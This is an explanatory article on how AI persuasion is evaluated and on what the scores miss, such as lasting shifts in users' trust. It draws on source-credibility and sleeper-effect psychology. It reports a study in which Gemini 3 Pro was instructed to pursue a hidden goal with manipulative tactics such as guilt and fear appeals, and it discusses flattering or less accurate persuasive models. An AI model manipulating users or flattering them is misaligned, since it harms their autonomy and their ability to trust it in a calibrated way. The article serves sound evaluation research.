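# Side effects of AI conversations beyond the targeted belief

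## How AI persuasion is tested and what the score leaves out

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how much a conversation with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, changes what people believe or do. Political scientists ran similar experiments on campaign advertisements and door-to-door canvassing before chatbots existed. Governments and AI companies now test AI models this way, partly to judge whether someone could use one to sway voters, patients or investors on a large scale.

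After the conversation, most of these experiments score only the target attitude, which is the belief or opinion that the researchers wanted to change. A secondary outcome is any other lasting change that the conversation causes. The person may trust the AI more or less, find it warmer (friendlier and better-meaning) or colder, or revise beliefs that never came up. Their deference, meaning how readily they adopt the AI's answer in a later decision, may also change.

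### The standard design

A participant first rates their agreement with a statement, such as that the police should use live facial recognition in public, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The participant then exchanges messages for several minutes with a model told to argue for one side, and afterwards rates the same statement again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, which gives the same ratings but has no persuasive conversation. Its members may instead chat with a model about something harmless, watch an unrelated video or read a text.

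The control group is there because people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. Some think harder the second time, and some answer carelessly. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so these changes appear in both. The difference between the groups' second ratings is therefore the effect of the conversation.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50. The people who talked to the persuasive model end at 61 and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 9 points, because the control group also rose by 2. To compare it with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 30, the standardised effect is 9/30 = 0.3, usually written d = 0.3 or 0.3 SD. (A variant called Hedges' g adds a correction for small samples.) Now suppose both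 groups also rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 5, averaging 3.3 after persuasion and 3.6 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 1.2. That is a standardised effect of −0.25. The loss of trust is nearly as large as the change in opinion on the topic, but researchers would miss it if they measured only opinion on the topic.

Studies of AI persuasion often report 95% confidence intervals and p-values. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if a study were repeated many times, 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true effect. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

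### What two large evaluations scored

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 19 models and 707 British political issues. Its headline figure of 76,977 participants counts many people more than once; 42,357 different people took part. Each person answered three questions about one issue on the 0–100 scale, explained the answer in writing, and then talked with a model for two to ten turns. The average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most people in the control group also chatted with a model, but on subjects such as cats, dogs and phones.

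A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.8 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 9.6), while a 200-word message by the same model moved it by about 6 points. Across models, an instruction to lead with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, whereas tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These shifts are large for a few minutes of text, but the participants had signed up for a survey. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body where several of the researchers work, cautioned in *How do AI models persuade?* that it is unclear how many people would sit through such conversations by choice.

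The researchers also surveyed participants again after a month, which few persuasion studies of this size do. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o and answered again, the effect had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17 in one set of conversations and from 8.99 to 3.75 in another, leaving 36% and 42% of it. The effect of the written message had faded less, from 6.05 points to 3.00. Conversation was almost three points more persuasive than text at first, but a month later the two were practically level. Even for the target attitude, a rating taken minutes after the chat can mislead about which method works better in the longer run.

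Participants in this study rated their trust in AI before the conversation. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model this rating, along with the participant's age, party and other details, so that it could tailor its case. Afterward, participants answered several questions about how the conversation had gone. The published analysis uses one of these, how much people felt they had learned, to check that information was what persuaded them. The supplement's tables report effects on policy opinions, the number and accuracy of the model's factual claims, and how much people felt they had learned, but they don't report any change in trust.

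Tests of newer models and reviews share this focus. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models, and measured their main outcome, agreement with a policy, immediately after the conversation. On immigration, the models raised the share of people in favour by about 20 percentage points, and a human campaign video raised it by 13.5. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders and found almost no average difference (g = 0.02). Ten of the 12 estimates concern attitudes, one an intention and one behaviour. The reviewers used only the outcome from each experiment that was closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. This rule is reasonable for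 their question, but it would have excluded a measure of trust even if the original researchers had collected one.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has used a broader test and draws on the results in the safety documents it publishes with its models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. A second group talked to a model with the same goal but no such instructions. The control group turned over flip cards that favoured one side.

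The researchers scored whether people strengthened or reversed their initial view, and whether they would then sign a petition, consult an adviser, or give up part of their bonus payment to back their choice. They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so 1 means no difference. In the finance study, 327 people switched to the investment that the explicitly manipulative model favoured and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. Among flip-card readers, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54 and an odds ratio of 3.44. The corresponding ratio was 2.10 for policy views and 1.34 for signing a petition. In health, neither AI group's behaviour differed reliably from the control group's.

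Measuring behaviour as well as opinion ratings is an improvement, because giving up money is stronger evidence of persuasion than moving a slider. But the petition, the investment and the supplement trial all follow from the view the conversation targeted. None of them shows whether the person would believe the same assistant on a different matter next week.

Akbulut and colleagues did collect answers that come closer to this. At the end, participants rated eight statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5, including that it was knowledgeable, balanced, helpful and mainly concerned with helping them decide well. An appendix gives the averages for the two AI groups in each domain. The researchers report statistical tests only between domains, which show that people rated the chatbot lower in health than in finance or policy. People who had read flip cards had no chatbot to rate, so the averages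 cannot show whether the conversation changed anyone's opinion of the AI.

The ratings allow one comparison, between the two models, because participants were randomly assigned to them. In public policy, the models were about equally persuasive and did not differ reliably on any of the four belief and behaviour measures. Participants rated the explicitly manipulative model as slightly less balanced, however, at 3.50 against 3.70. This is a small effect of 0.16 standard deviations (one SD is about 1.25 points). With about 1,190 people in each group, the difference is probably not due to chance, although the paper does not test this. Helpfulness ratings were almost identical (4.24 and 4.25). In health, the same change of instructions went with a clearly better impression, as participants rated the explicitly manipulative model as more knowledgeable, at 3.32 against 2.78, or about 0.4 SD.

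Participants also answered five questions about AI in general, which the researchers describe as a measure of generalised trust. The questions come from an established attitude scale and ask, for instance, whether AI will improve the person's life and whether it threatens humanity, so they measure optimism about the technology more than confidence in what a given assistant says. Flip-card readers could answer them too, and because assignment was random, comparing the groups' final answers would have been informative even without a rating at the start. Neither the results nor the appendices report this comparison.

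### The argument for measuring more

The case for scoring secondary outcomes rests on three premises: people use the same assistant repeatedly, their view of it after one conversation affects how they respond to its next message, and a score for one belief cannot show a change in that view. If all three hold, an evaluation meant to predict a model's influence in regular use has to measure people's view of the assistant as well as the targeted belief.

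A rough calculation with invented percentages shows why the omission could matter. Suppose two models each move opinion by 9 points in a first conversation. One leaves people slightly warier, so each later conversation, on a new topic, has 5% less effect than the one before. The other leaves them slightly more receptive, so each later conversation has 5% more effect. In the tenth conversation, the warier users move by 5.7 points and the more receptive ones by 14. The standard test would give both models the same score because it measures one belief in a single session. Real changes might not compound this steadily.

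Some of the premises are more secure than others. Whether people return to the same assistant can be checked in a product's usage logs. They do return to a general-purpose assistant on their phone, but may not return to a campaign chatbot they meet once as voters. The argument depends mostly on the claim that a person's view of the assistant affects how they receive its next message. This is a version of an old idea in psychology, that persuasion depends partly on source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy the receiver thinks the source is. Evidence for the claim has to come from experiments in which people receive a second message or piece of advice after their view of the source has shifted. A correlation between trust and agreement in one sitting is much weaker support, since people may trust an assistant because it has just convinced them.

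Someone's belief about a topic is distinct from their opinion of the person or program that argued for it. Measuring both is justified if they change differently often enough. If trust rose in step with every gain on the target attitude, the existing score would be a fair proxy for both. The DeepMind study offers modest evidence that the proxy can fail, since its policy ratings showed two equally persuasive models leaving different impressions of balance. Stronger evidence would come from studies that measure belief and trust in the same people against a proper control group, as researchers did in experiments where a model promoted conspiracy theories, or that follow people through everyday use, as one field trial did for eight weeks.

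### Objections, and what would bear on them

One objection is that the change in the targeted belief may be the harm that matters. If a chatbot talks someone out of a vaccine or into a bad investment, the damage is done whatever the person thinks of the chatbot afterwards, and an evaluator with a limited budget should spend it on measuring that damage well. The objection is strongest for single, high-stakes conversations. Comparing the size and duration of the side effects with those of the change in belief would help assess it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of the effect on opinion remained after a month. Evaluators could reasonably ignore changes in trust if they were tiny, vanished within days, or didn't affect later decisions. But if one conversation measurably changed how people treated advice on unrelated matters weeks later, the target score would understate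 the model's influence.

Measuring more outcomes also makes chance findings more likely. The DeepMind study measured eight impressions in three domains, which allows 24 comparisons between the two AI groups. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look statistically significant would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. The true figure is lower because ratings by the same person tend to move together. The gap in perceived balance described above was found by looking through a table of these comparisons. By a rough calculation from the published averages, it is large enough to survive a strict correction for 24 tests, but a result noticed after the fact still needs confirmation. A second study could confirm it by naming the outcome in advance and finding the same change in new participants.

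The third worry is how to interpret a change in trust. A rise may be deserved, because someone who has had a clear and accurate explanation has good reason to rely more on its source. An evaluation that counted every gain in trust as a harm would penalise good assistants. Trust should instead be judged by whether it is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the source's reliability. Accuracy data from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest how trust could become miscalibrated. When instructed to lead with facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o became more persuasive and made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but fact-checking rated only 62% of its claims as accurate, against 78% under other instructions. If people trusted the model more after those conversations, their trust rose when the model was less reliable. Comparing trust ratings with the accuracy of the conversation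 would show whether this happens. A later task in which the assistant is sometimes right and sometimes wrong would be a better test, because it would show whether people become more likely to follow only its good advice or all of its advice.

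## Laboratory research on the credibility and warmth of human sources

For more than seventy years, psychologists have tested whether people respond differently to the same words depending on who they think wrote them. Most of these experiments test how a source's credibility affects the receiver's opinion. Some researchers also recorded how a message changes the receiver's view of its source, which is closer to what an AI conversation might do to a user's trust. That effect makes sense only alongside the main findings.

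### The same article under two names

In the classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Yale psychologists Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a history course a booklet of four articles on open questions of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. They had written two versions of each article, which argued opposite sides using essentially the same facts. Each article ended with one of two possible source names, one that they expected students to trust and one that they expected students to distrust. Each booklet contained two names of each kind.

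Five days earlier, the students had filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, with the relevant questions scattered among unrelated ones. They had also rated the trustworthiness of a long list of people and publications. One of the researchers then visited the class as a guest lecturer, handed out the booklets as part of a survey about newspaper and magazine reading, and asked for the students' opinions again immediately afterwards. The main analysis covers the 61 students who came to every session, with a total of 244 article readings. The table gives the net change in opinion, which is the percentage of readings that moved a student towards the article's position minus the percentage that moved a student away from it.

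| Topic | Trusted source (share rating it trustworthy) | Distrusted source (share rating it trustworthy) | Net change, trusted | Net change, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines without prescription | A medical journal (94.7%) | A mass-circulation picture magazine (5.9%) | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Atomic submarines | The physicist Robert Oppenheimer (93.7%) | The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* (1.3%) | 36.0% | 0.0% |
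| Blame for the steel shortage | A government planning bulletin (80.9%) | A right-wing newspaper columnist (17.0%) | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Future of cinemas | *Fortune* magazine (89.2%) | A film-gossip columnist (21.2%) | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All four | | | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The overall gap of 16.4 points is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Students learned the content of the articles with distrusted names almost as well, answering 3.26 of four factual questions correctly, against 3.36 for the trusted names, but they accepted it less often. On cinemas, the gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*, but with about 30 readings per name, the difference is one reader.

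There was no version with a neutral name, so the result could mean that trusted names helped, that distrusted names hurt, or both. The result also covers only opinions held minutes after reading. Later research, including *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988), studied how the influence of a distrusted source's message can grow with time.

### Expertise, trustworthiness and warmth

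Unlike *Pravda*, Oppenheimer knew nuclear physics, and the students thought he would tell the truth about it. A Macmillan social psychology textbook defines a credible source as one that is both expert and trustworthy. Sources often have only one of these qualities. A car dealer may know an engine well but have a reason to hide its faults, while an honest friend may know nothing about engines.

Researchers have often measured only trustworthiness or only expertise and called it credibility. Hovland and Weiss asked only how trustworthy each source was, on a five-point scale. Thirty years later, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, asked about expertise: how qualified the speaker was to talk about the topic, from 1 to 11. A user could easily give an AI model a high score on one of these questions and a low score on the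 other.

*Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008), a review of the field, describes a 1995 experiment in which people examined a message more carefully when they had reason to doubt its source's honesty than when the source was clearly trustworthy. The researchers inferred how carefully people read from the effect of argument quality, because careful readers agree more with strong arguments than with weak ones, while inattentive readers respond to both in much the same way. If the same holds for AI, a user who becomes slightly suspicious of a model may start checking what it writes. A trust questionnaire would record the loss of trust but miss the checking, which might leave the user better protected.

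Perceived warmth overlaps with trustworthiness because both involve the source's intentions, but it has little to do with competence. Psychologists commonly treat warmth and competence as separate dimensions on which people judge one another. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reports a related experiment that varied whether a message came from a likable or unlikable source and whether it contained two arguments or six. Readers who expected to discuss the topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the source's likability made no difference to them. Among readers who expected to discuss something else, likability mattered more than the number of arguments.

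Liking a source can still change how credible it seems. Chung and Waheed (2016) note that citizens who favour a politician may also come to believe that the politician is credible and right on the issues. A friendly AI could therefore seem more accurate than it is. Researchers can detect this only if they ask about warmth and competence separately and compare the competence ratings with the model's error rate.

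### When credibility does not help

Chanthika Pornpitakpan's *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) reviews five decades of research. Studies that only compare credible with less credible sources mostly find the credible ones more persuasive. Studies that also vary something else show that credibility makes a source less persuasive under some conditions. Pornpitakpan sorts these conditions into five groups: other features of the source, the message, the channel, the receiver, and the kind of change the persuader wants.

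One such condition is when people can use their own behaviour as a guide to what they think. Dholakia and Sternthal (1977), in *Highly Credible Sources*, found that a source of low credibility then produced more favourable attitudes than a highly credible one. They drew on self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their attitudes from what they do. Someone who signs a petition because a famous expert asked can attribute the signature to the expert, while someone who signs for an unimpressive stranger has fewer explanations available and may conclude that they support the cause. When people had no such behavioural cue, high credibility did not make their attitudes less favourable.

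In a more recent experiment, *When do sources persuade*, political scientists tested whether changing a source's credibility changes how much it persuades people. They tried to raise or lower the credibility of an invented news outlet, randomly assigned people to read opinion pieces attributed to its editorial board, and surveyed them in three waves. People's views of the outlet changed, and the change lasted, but the effect on persuasion was limited. It appeared most clearly when the researchers had raised the outlet's credibility and its editorials argued for conservative positions. A lasting change in how people see a source therefore does not guarantee a matching change in how much it persuades them. If the same is true of AI, trust ratings alone will be a poor predictor of its later influence.

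### The elaboration likelihood model

The leading explanation of these mixed results is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message. When people are motivated and able to do this, whether they change their minds depends mostly on the quality of the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. When people lack the motivation or ability, they rely on simple signals such as an impressive title, which is called the peripheral route.

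Petty and colleagues tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. The researchers varied three things. The exam would begin either next year, when it would affect the listeners, or in ten years, when it would not. The recording was supposedly based on a report by either a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Its eight arguments were either strong, with statistics and data, or weak, with quotations and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author who had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious job.

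The source of the report affected agreement more than the strength of its arguments did when the exam was ten years away, but less when it was a year away and would affect the students themselves. Attributing the report to the commission raised agreement by about 0.7 on the study's standardised scale when the exam was ten years away and by about 0.1 when it was a year away, averaged over strong and weak arguments. Strong arguments produced more agreement than weak ones, by about 0.3 with the distant exam and 1.1 with the nearer one.

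Reliance on a source's title is only one way a source can affect persuasion. Petty and Briñol list several, and the example of a dentist who recommends a new toothpaste can illustrate them all.

A shopper in a hurry sees the word "dentist" on a box of toothpaste and buys it without considering the evidence. The dentist's profession serves as a shortcut, or cue. Opinion changes made this way tend to be less durable and easier for a counterargument to undo.

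A shopper with a little more time wonders whether the manufacturer paid the dentist, and so reads the leaflet closely. Here the source affects how much the shopper thinks. Close reading makes the leaflet more persuasive if its evidence is good and less persuasive if its evidence is bad.

Now suppose the shopper has sensitive teeth, cares a great deal about the choice, and finds that the leaflet reports mixed results. Knowing that a dentist wrote it biases the shopper toward a generous reading of those results. In a 1994 experiment that Petty and Briñol describe, expertise had this effect when the topic was important and the message was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. When the topic was unimportant, expertise worked as a simple cue.

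The same shopper might instead read an unsigned leaflet, form an opinion, and only then learn that a dentist wrote it. This makes the shopper more confident in whatever they already thought, which can make the leaflet less persuasive if they thought poorly of it. In two experiments, people read strong or weak arguments for a fictitious painkiller called Confrin, then learned that the text came from either a federal research agency or a 14-year-old's class report. Strong arguments were more persuasive when they came from the agency, but weak ones were less persuasive, because the agency's name made readers surer of their objections. The source affected confidence in this way only when people learned about it after reading.

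Finally, the dentist may have excellent teeth after using the toothpaste for twenty years. A careful shopper would take this as evidence that the product works, so a feature of the source serves as an argument.

People who open a chatbot usually know from the start that they are talking to an AI, so the model predicts that their opinion of it will serve as a shortcut for judging the answers or bias how they interpret them. An effect on confidence would be more likely when someone reads a text and learns afterwards that an AI wrote it. Users will also vary in how much they think about the answers. A person deciding on an operation will probably examine the assistant's reasons, but someone who uses an assistant to avoid thinking about a tax form has little motivation to do so, like the students whose exam was ten years away. An evaluation on topics that participants don't care about may therefore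 exaggerate how much trust in the AI matters for consequential decisions, while one on topics they care about may understate how much it matters for routine ones.

### How a message changes the view of its source

Petty and colleagues also collected evidence on the reverse effect, that of the arguments on the speaker's perceived expertise. To check that students had noticed the difference between the commission and the high school class, they asked how qualified the speaker was, "regardless of how you felt about what the author had to say". Students who had been told about the commission gave an average of 6.8 out of 11, against 5.7 for the high school class. Students who heard strong arguments gave 7.6, against 4.9 for those who heard weak ones. Despite the question's instruction, the arguments affected perceived expertise more than the credential did, by about 1.1 standard deviations compared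 with about 0.4, as calculated from the published test statistics.

If the same holds for AI, well-argued answers will make a model seem more expert whether it supports or challenges the user. The experiment's arguments counted as "strong" because they had produced mainly favourable thoughts in an earlier group of students, which shows that they were persuasive but not that they were true. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructions to lead with facts made GPT-4o more persuasive but less accurate. If users judge expertise as the Missouri students did, those instructions could also have made the model seem more knowledgeable while it made more errors.

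#### Agreement with the receiver

People also judge a source by whether it agrees with them. After collecting the students' booklets, Hovland and Weiss asked whether each article's author had presented the facts fairly. When the article carried a trusted name, readers who already held its position called the author fair in 78.3% of cases, compared with 57.9% for readers who disagreed or had no opinion. For distrusted names, the figures were 60.5% and 51.9%. The gaps were similar when the researchers asked whether the facts justified the author's conclusion. Both versions of each article used essentially the same facts, so differences in the evidence are unlikely to explain much of this. However, the comparison is imperfect because it groups undecided readers with opponents.

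The simple prediction is that an AI that affirms its user will seem fairer than one that challenges the user, even if both present the same facts. It is less certain whether one such impression changes a source's general reputation. Hovland and Weiss found that students did not significantly change their ratings of the sources' trustworthiness after reading the articles. *Pravda* and *Fortune* had long-established reputations, and a single article added little to what students knew. An unfamiliar chatbot may be easier to re-evaluate, as the invented news outlet was, but a user who has had hundreds of conversations with an assistant may be as settled in their view of it as the students were in their views of the publications.

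#### Arguing against one's own interest

A source can gain trust by arguing for something that seems to go against its own interests. The Macmillan textbook quotes a Democratic politician who says that his party has no monopoly on good ideas and that the Republicans have a lot to offer. Listeners expect politicians to praise their own side, so they are more likely to attribute praise for the other side to honesty.

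An example with invented numbers shows how this reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant is honest and a 50% chance that its makers built it to please. The user is unsure whether their business plan is sound. They expect an honest assistant to approve it half the time and one built to please to approve it 90% of the time. If the assistant criticises the plan, the probability that it is honest rises to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 83%. If it approves the plan, the probability falls to 36%.

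Now suppose the user is almost certain that the plan is good, and expects an honest assistant to approve it 95% of the time. Criticism would then lower the user's estimate that the assistant is honest to 33%, because an honest assistant would be even less likely to object than a flattering one. Approval would leave the estimate almost unchanged, at 51%. This could explain why people gain credibility by arguing against their own interest, even though Hovland and Weiss found that readers think authors who agree with them are fairer. Challenges should build trust among users who are unsure of themselves and suspect flattery, and reduce it among users who are confident. To test this, researchers would have to record how certain people are before the conversation and what they think the AI is trying to do.

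People's beliefs about the assistant's aims could also reverse the result. A conservative user who suspects that a company has given its model liberal views may find the model more honest when it agrees with conservative positions, because the user did not expect it to.

#### Noticing an attempt to persuade

Sometimes people form an opinion of a source because they realise that it is trying to influence them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that psychologists had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. They proposed that consumers use sales attempts to refine their attitudes towards both the product and the seller. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, define persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

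Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* describe how people use their knowledge of persuasion tactics together with what they know about the topic and the persuader. A car buyer may know that "another customer is interested" is a standard way to create urgency, that a certain dealer is pushy, and that the car is overpriced. According to Friestad and Wright's change-of-meaning principle, people respond differently to an action once they recognise it as a tactic. A buyer who recognises the remark about another customer as a tactic stops treating it as information about demand and starts treating it as information about the dealer.

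Praise from a chatbot could change meaning in the same way. "That's an excellent question" may make an assistant seem warm until the user notices that every question gets the same compliment. An assistant's aim is more obvious when it argues with the user, so under the model, users should become suspicious of challenges sooner than of affirmation. But people also judge whether a tactic is appropriate, according to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, and a user may regard an open argument with evidence as fair. The same notes cite a 2000 study showing that people infer a persuasive motive more readily when such motives come easily to mind and they have mental capacity to spare. Someone debugging code or dealing with a family crisis may miss flattery that they would notice in an advertisement.

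The meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) concludes that most studies link persuasion knowledge, which includes recognising attempts to persuade, to less favourable views of what marketers do, although results vary considerably. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, combined 61 papers and found that telling people a company had paid for content lowered their opinion of the brand and reduced credibility. Such a disclosure changes what people believe about the source's motives but doesn't affect its expertise, so an AI whose maker disclosed that advertisers paid for its recommendations might seem less trustworthy but no less knowledgeable.

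However, suspicion does not always protect the target attitude. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, point out that people who expect a highly persuasive appeal may move towards its position before they hear it, because this spares them the embarrassment of giving in later. A warning that an AI is very persuasive could therefore make users trust it less but agree with it more. Researchers would need to measure both trust and agreement to detect this, since they might otherwise mistake the loss of trust for resistance to persuasion.

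### How far the findings carry over to AI

These experiments mostly used American students and short, fixed messages from people or publications. A chatbot can answer objections, change its tone and correct itself, so users judge it by how it responds as well as by what it argues. A good reply to a hard objection may raise its perceived expertise more than a recorded speech could, and an evasive reply may lower it more.

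Findings about a source's motives are harder to apply to AI. Listeners know roughly what a politician or car dealer stands to gain. Users may think that an AI has no interests, that it serves the company that made it, or that it wants to be liked, and the predicted reaction to the same answer depends on which of these they believe. A user who thinks the AI has nothing to gain would have no reason to trust it more for giving an unwelcome opinion.

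The form of the conversation may also affect how much users attend to the source. A persuasion textbook from Guilford Press (2016) describes two early studies in which people paid more attention to the source's characteristics when messages were live or on video than when they were written. If so, users of a text chatbot would focus on the content, and the AI's perceived character would matter less than in a spoken conversation. But a chatbot writes in the first person and addresses the user directly, unlike the printed messages in those studies. Researchers could test this by giving the same answers as an unsigned article, a text chat and a voice conversation, and measuring perceived warmth and expertise after each.

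## Delayed persuasion: the sleeper effect and whether it applies to AI

People who distrust a source may reject its message at first but be persuaded by it later, once they forget the source or stop connecting it with the message. Psychologists call this delayed rise in influence the sleeper effect. A discounting cue is the information that made people reject the message, such as a disreputable author or an editor's note that the article is false.

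A sleeper effect would matter for AI because researchers usually measure opinion within minutes of a conversation. Someone who distrusts a chatbot might report no change that day and still drift towards its position over the following weeks. The immediate measurement would then understate the effect on the target attitude and make the user's distrust look more protective than it was.

### The army films and the four-week follow-up

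During the Second World War, the US Army showed soldiers a series of propaganda films called *Why We Fight*. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949) surveyed soldiers either five days or nine weeks after they saw one of the films and compared them with soldiers who had not seen it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis of later experiments, reports that the gap between viewers and non-viewers was larger after nine weeks. This was surprising because persuasion normally fades. Hovland and his colleagues offered four explanations, and the one that shaped later work was that soldiers forgot where an idea came from sooner than they forgot the idea. But every viewer saw the same film from the same source, so the study could not show that distrust of the army had initially weakened the film's effect.

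Hovland and Weiss supplied the missing comparison in 1951. They gave students articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources, and questioned the same students again four weeks later. By then, according to a caption in Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, the credibility of the source no longer mattered. Kumkale and Albarracín calculate that agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations across the four topics. The groups were so small that each estimate is compatible with no change.

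Most students could still name the source after four weeks, which was evidence against simple forgetting. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people remember both the source and the argument but lose the link between them. A student might remember reading *Pravda* and remember an argument about submarines without thinking of the two together.

If so, a reminder of the source should undo the effect. Kelman and Hovland (1953) tested this by reminding some participants of a distrusted source just before asking for their opinions a second time. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among those reminded and rose by 0.11 among the others. These changes fit the theory, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. In a 1972 experiment, Weber varied how often the message named its source and found a similar pattern. After seven weeks, agreement had fallen by 0.76 among people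 who had seen the distrusted name 22 times and had barely changed (+0.02) among those who had seen it twice.

### Absolute and relative sleeper effects

The early researchers mostly compared trusted sources with distrusted ones. In such a comparison, a distrusted source can seem to gain influence when the trusted one has only lost it. The invented scores below show the difference on a 0–100 scale of agreement. Each cell gives the average just after reading, followed by the average six weeks later.

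| Pattern | Trusted source | Distrusted source | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative sleeper effect | 64 → 55 | 53 → 53 | 50 → 50 |
| Absolute sleeper effect | 64 → 57 | 51 → 57 | 50 → 50 |
| Fading backfire | 64 → 55 | 43 → 50 | 50 → 50 |

In the relative effect, the trusted source's advantage shrinks from 11 points to 2, but nobody becomes more persuaded. Only the absolute effect shows a delayed gain for the distrusted source. Scores also rise in the bottom row, but those readers had moved away from the message and are returning to where they would have been without it. Researchers cannot distinguish this recovery from persuasion without a no-message group.

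Researchers can easily produce the relative effect but have struggled to produce the absolute one. In 1971, Cook reviewed 13 relevant experiments and found little evidence of an absolute effect. Capon and Hulbert concluded in 1973 that the sleeper effect was too unreliable to be worth pursuing. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) ran seven tests with 656 participants and found only the relative effect. However, many of the failures are weak evidence against an absolute effect, because the typical experiment had only 27 people in the group that received the discounting cue, too few to detect a small effect.

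Gruder and colleagues (1978) argued that most experiments had not tested the sleeper effect fairly, because a fair test must meet four conditions. The message must clearly persuade people when it stands alone, and the cue must completely cancel that influence at first. People must then stop connecting the cue with the message, and they must do so before the message loses all its influence.

To meet these conditions, they had students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underline its main arguments. The students then saw one of several discounting cues. Some read an editor's note saying the article's conclusion was false. Others read overbearing phrases, such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", which tend to provoke resistance. The table gives the results of their second experiment in standard deviations, as Kumkale and Albarracín calculated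 them.

| Discounting cue | Persuasion at first, compared with no message | Change about six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Note that did not restate the conclusion | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Overbearing phrases | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| Note that restated the conclusion | 0.15 | +0.23 |
| Overbearing phrases and a note that restated the conclusion | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Overbearing phrases and a note that did not restate it | 0.07 | +0.44 |

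Only the last two increases are statistically significant, and they occurred where the cue had cancelled nearly all the initial persuasion, as the second condition requires. But part of this pattern is arithmetical, because both columns use the first opinion rating. A group that happened to score low at the start would show little initial persuasion and a large later rise. An article about a traffic law produced no sleeper effect, but its cue had failed to cancel the message's effect.

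### Dissociation or differential decay

Hovland and Weiss's idea, called dissociation, is that people stop connecting the message with its source in memory. Pratkanis and colleagues proposed an alternative, differential decay, in which the article and the editor's note act like two opposing messages and the note's influence fades faster.

Suppose the article alone would raise agreement by 12 points and the note alone would lower it by 12, so readers' views don't change at first. Six weeks later, the article still adds 6 points but the note subtracts only 2, so readers agree 4 points more than they did at the start. On this account, ordinary forgetting produces the sleeper effect because the note's influence fades faster than the article's.

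The theories differ on whether the order of the cue and the message should matter. If links in memory weaken with time, a sleeper effect should appear in either order. Under differential decay, a cue that comes first should prevent the effect. Readers warned in advance argue with the message as they read, so it never gains much influence, and they store the message and the cue as a unit.

Pratkanis and colleagues tested this in 16 computer-based experiments with 478 participants, who read many short messages about products or policies and gave their opinions after a varying number of other screens. In the first four experiments, the source's name came before the message, and the researchers found only relative sleeper effects. They then began to vary the order. In the seventh experiment, a cue placed after the message produced a clear sleeper effect (0.31 on their standardised measure of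 change), but a nearly exact repetition produced almost none (0.04). Across all 16 experiments, the average was 0.065 when the cue came after the message and −0.016 when it came before or with it.

They found a larger effect when they repeated Gruder's experiment on the four-day week with 400 students, 294 of whom they reached by telephone six weeks later. Agreement rose significantly when the editor's note followed the article (0.30) and fell slightly when it came first (−0.08). Only 8.4% of the students could still recall what the note said.

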